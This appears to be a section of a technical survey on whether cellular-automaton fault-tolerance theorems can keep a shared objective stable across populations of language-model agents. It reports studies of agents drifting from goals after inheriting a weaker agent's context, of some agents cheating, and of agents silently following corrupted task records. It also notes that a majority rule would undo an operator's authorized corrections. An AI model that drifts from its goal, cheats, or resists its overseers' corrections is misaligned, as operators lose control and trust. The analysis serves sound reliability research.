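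*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) examines population size most directly. It finds that the effect of size on a coordination game is nonlinear and differs between models. Above a critical size, the simulations follow deterministic predictions of which convention a population will reach from a given starting point. These predictions do not cover how long random errors would take to move a large population away from that convention.

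*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest counterpart to the noise rate ε. Its agents each hold a number between 0 and 1 and try to agree on a common value. At every update, an agent produces a false result with a fixed probability, and some agents may also misreport their numbers by a limited amount. As a defence, agents repeat each query with slightly altered inputs, discard the extreme replies and average the rest. Hu and colleagues report that this prevents false values from spreading in simulations. But any common value counts as agreement, so the population does not have to preserve the one it started with.

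Measuring how long a convention lasts would take much longer runs than most of these. If the chance of losing a convention were the same in every round and its average lifetime were only 400 rounds, 40 populations would all keep it for 30 rounds about one time in twenty. Small populations could also make an unreliable memory look reliable, as small lattices can.

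## Whether the theorems' assumptions hold for AI agents

Suppose that a thousand language-model agents work on a long project and have to keep the same objective throughout. The theorems about cellular automata seem to show how they could do this without a central controller. The argument by analogy goes as follows:

1. Each agent is a cell, which reads its neighbours' messages and updates its state by a fixed rule.
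2. The shared objective is the stored state.
3. The agents' mistakes are noise.
4. Some local rules preserve a stored state for a very long time despite noise.
5. Agents that check their neighbours in a suitable way can therefore preserve their objective for a very long time.

Toom and Gács proved the fourth statement for cellular automata. The first three are comparisons, and the conclusion follows only if the agents meet the theorems' assumptions.

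### Who makes the comparison

*Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the most explicit mapping from cellular automata to AI agents. A cell's state becomes a bounded memory of text and data, its rule becomes a small language model with frozen weights, and the lattice becomes any directed network. The experimenter loads the goal into memory as data at the start. Ferreira uses the mapping mainly to design experiments that hold the agent constant while varying the population's size and wiring.

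Other papers borrow from the theory of fault tolerance. *Odds Law* (2026) presents a theorem about problem-solving as the analogue of von Neumann's result and its successors, with verification in place of error correction. In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapt ideas from Dijkstra and later work to agents that keep responding while their answers get worse. Neighbours score each agent's work, exclude an agent whose scores stay low, and readmit it once it recovers. While some agents were degraded, the system answered 83.9% of benchmark questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for the best alternative. However, Chen and colleagues use "closure" to mean that an excluded agent stays excluded until it recovers, which they measure in experiments, whereas Dijkstra's closure requires that every possible move from a legitimate state lead to another legitimate state.

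*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the mapping fails when an agent divides a job among subagents. Toom's cells all hold copies of the same bit, but the subagents work on different subtasks, so adding more of them provides no redundancy. If a job needs 20 subtasks and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds only 82% of the time. The mapping can therefore apply to an objective that all the agents hold, but not to the work they divide.

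### Where the objective is stored

The theorems assume that faults never change a cell's transition rule. *A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021) makes the same assumption about its machine's program.

An agent's weights and fixed instructions resemble the rule, while its conversation and notes resemble the state. Long-running agents have many other kinds of lasting state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists task ledgers, permissions, credentials and commitments, among others. An objective could be stored in any of these places.

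If an agent's objective is in its weights, or in instructions that nothing can overwrite, it is part of the rule. The theorems then assume that the objective survives, and voting among neighbours does nothing to preserve it.

If the objective is in the agent's context or memory, it is part of the state, and errors can change it. A wrong state also does more damage in an agent than in a cell. A cell that wrongly holds 1 still takes the same majority vote as every other cell, but wrong text in an agent's context can change how the agent treats other text, including whether it keeps checking its objective. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this in a simulated stock-trading task. Recent models mostly kept their goal under direct pressure, but often abandoned it when their context began with the actions of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.

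One reply is to count only the frozen model as the rule and everything in the context as state, so that the rule stays intact by definition. But someone would still have to show that this rule removes errors from any context that errors might produce, including one that contains an instruction to stop checking. Toom's vote has only eight possible inputs, and it is monotone, so changing a wrong input to a correct one never makes its output worse. In Vaid's experiments, some agents cheated after seeing only honest work, while none cheated when the record was empty. An empty record is not the same as a wrong neighbour, so this result does not strictly violate monotonicity, but it gives little reason to assume that agents are monotone.

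A more practical option is to have an ordinary program insert the original objective from a read-only file before every call to the model. Gács's automaton does something similar when each colony rewrites its program before computing. Inserting the objective this way probably works better than voting if the file and the program are secure. But the system then relies on a central store to preserve the objective and no longer needs the theorems. The agent's other records can still mislead it. Ding and colleagues warn that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily.

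### When agents fail together

Toom's noise condition requires the probability that n given cells all go wrong at given times to be at most εⁿ. Suppose that 1,000 agents run the same model, and that a common cause, such as a faulty update, makes all of them err at a given step with probability 10⁻⁶. The condition then requires

ε¹⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 10⁻⁶, and hence ε ≥ 10^(−0.006) ≈ 0.986.

The theorem guarantees nothing at such a noise rate. Even the simulated threshold of Toom's rule under one-sided noise is only about 0.053. The condition would hold at that value only if the common cause had a probability below about 10⁻¹²⁷⁵.

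Local correction can still preserve the agents' objective between common failures if their other errors are rare and nearly independent. But a common failure that gives every agent the same wrong objective leaves no correct copy to recover from. If such a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁶ per step, it happens after a million steps on average, and adding agents does not postpone it. At one step per minute, a million steps take almost two years, which may be enough for many projects. This is a much weaker guarantee than a lifetime that grows exponentially with the side length of the lattice.

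An agent's errors can also be correlated over time. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of being degraded for 100 steps in a row, and a degraded agent errs half the time, independently at each step. The chance that it errs at all 100 steps is at least 0.01 × 0.5¹⁰⁰. Toom's theorem requires this chance to be at most ε¹⁰⁰, so ε must be at least about 0.48. Excluding such agents, as Chen and colleagues do, addresses this problem, but Toom's theorem doesn't cover a network that changes in this way.

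Copies of one model can also share everyday mistakes. Ferreira calls them a "maximally correlated ensemble" and finds that adding copies helps only when their errors are not too correlated. Different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

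Choosing models that differ more may reduce shared errors, but the noise condition requires the probability of a joint failure to fall exponentially with the number of agents. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models generate text by measuring how well their outputs compress together, then compared the models' mistakes on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the least similar.

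Majority voting among different programs can reduce failures even when the programs don't fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 programs that various coding agents had written in three languages from the same specification. On a million test inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, without which the single-program average would have been about 173.

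Toom's theorem also requires every cell to follow the same deterministic rule, which a mixed population does not. Memory can survive without this condition. Swart and colleagues proved that cells on a triangular lattice keep their value at low noise even if each cell picks one of three different majority votes at random for every update. Their proof covers noise rates up to 7.7 × 10⁻¹³, and simulations suggest that the threshold is about 0.031. But those cells choose again at every update, whereas an agent usually keeps the same model, along with that model's particular mistakes.

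### Recognizing a wrong objective

Toom's cells and Dijkstra's machines compare symbols, which are either equal or not. People usually state objectives in sentences, so an agent has to judge whether two different wordings mean the same thing. Suppose that four agents in a row hold these versions:

- Reduce customer complaints.
- Reduce the number of complaints we receive.
- Make customers less likely to file complaints.
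- Make complaints harder to file.

When agents check only for approximate agreement, small differences can add up along the network while every local check succeeds. Each agent might accept its neighbour's version of a text as a paraphrase, even though the last version defeats the purpose of the first. This cannot happen when the checks require equality, because if each symbol equals the next, the first equals the last.

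A wrong record may also look normal. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), random errors corrupted a stored list of tasks. When the only error was marking an unfinished task as done, all 12 runs failed. Most of the damage came from agents silently following the wrong record.

The agents could store the objective as a fixed text and compare it letter by letter. This comparison is exact, but it protects only the wording. Ron and colleagues gave all the coding agents they tested the same specification, which left open how to calculate a certain angle. Two methods were equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results under the specification's rule for comparing rounded numbers. Copying the text perfectly would not have removed this ambiguity.

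Some objectives can be tested exactly. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) notes that proof assistants and compilers can act as strong local verifiers. An agent can use a proof assistant to check a neighbour's proof without trusting the neighbour's judgement. The check establishes that the proof is valid, but not that the agents are proving the right theorem.

Less exact checks can also help if their errors are independent. *Odds Law* measures a check by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it passes right answers than wrong ones. If a check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the ratio is 9. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1 after it passes one check and 81 to 1 after it passes two independent ones. If the second check comes from a copy of the same model and always repeats the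 first verdict, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

### Error rates and changing networks

In the naming game, Llama-3.1 agents abandoned the letter M 0.1% of the time after two successes with it. That rate is well below the threshold found in simulations of Toom's rule under one-sided noise, but 12 times the best proved threshold, 1/12,000. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1/12,000 would take about 36,000 independent trials without an error. That result would still cover only the kinds of context tested, whereas the theorems' error bound ε has to hold in every situation the agents may encounter.

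Each of these thresholds also applies only to a particular rule. The threshold for Toom's rule applies to an agent with a 1% error rate only if the agent takes the majority vote that the rule specifies. An ordinary program could take that vote for the agent, probably with far fewer errors. The program would then preserve the text of the objective, and the language model would only have to interpret it.

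The network is easier to control. Toom's rule requires every cell to check its neighbours in the same two directions, and a designer can assign each agent two fixed neighbours on a grid. The theorem does not cover agents that choose their own contacts or that start and stop during a project.

A changing network is not always worse, however. Gács describes a rule for a line of cells that deletes every neighbouring pair 01 and joins the remaining ends. For example, an island of three 1s disappears like this:

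0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 → 0 0 1 1 0 0 → 0 1 0 0 → 0 0

The rule removes islands of 0s in the same way. For ordinary cellular automata on a line, no comparably simple rule is known to work under noise. Toom proved that a version of this system keeps its memory under one-sided noise, but no one has yet proved this for other noise. Each deletion removes a correct cell along with a wrong one. In two dimensions, removing cells would leave an irregular network, for which Gács sees no straightforward version of the theory.

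### Preserving an objective and having the right one

If agents met all these assumptions, Toom's rule would protect a wrong objective just as well as a right one, because it treats 0 and 1 alike.

The rule would also undo deliberate corrections, because it applies equally to authorized changes and accidental errors. If an operator corrects the objective in a block of 10 × 10 agents, the rule erases the block like any other island of errors and restores the old objective within 19 steps, plus any delay caused by noise. The operator would have to change the whole population at once, or at least a full row and a full column on a grid with joined edges.

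A designer could instead build the right objective into the rule, so that agents return to it from any state. This is closer to Dijkstra's ring, which returns to whatever states its designer declared legitimate, even if the designer chose badly. The agents also couldn't store a different objective later, because the rule would correct it as an error.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, face the same limit in control systems where a language model occasionally adjusts the targets of a conventional controller. They treat the model's mistakes as bounded deviations from ideal settings, which they take as given. If the controller tolerates such deviations, the system should stay close to its ideal behaviour. They call this "a design template, not a theorem".

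The table compares several designs with the assumptions. Only the first two rows rest on proofs.

| Case | Does the rule stay intact? | Can parts fail together? | Can neighbours recognize errors? | Is the network fixed? | What does the system preserve or restore? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toom's rule | Assumed | Only within the noise condition | Islands shrink under a vote on bits | Yes | The starting value |
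| Dijkstra's ring | Assumed | Yes, if faults then stop | Machines compare numbers | Yes | The designer's specification |
| Copies of one model, objective in memory | Weights can, but context affects behaviour | Yes, often | Wording is easier to check than meaning | If the designer fixes it | At best, the starting objective |
| Different models, objective in memory | Same as for copies | Yes, but less often | Same as for copies | If the designer fixes it | At best, the starting objective |
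| Agents that reload a read-only objective | If the file and program are secure | Yes, in interpreting the text | Exact for the text, uncertain for its meaning | Not necessary | The text in the file |
| Agents with an exact checker | If the checker is secure | Yes, but the checker rejects invalid work | Yes, within the specification | Not necessary | The specification |
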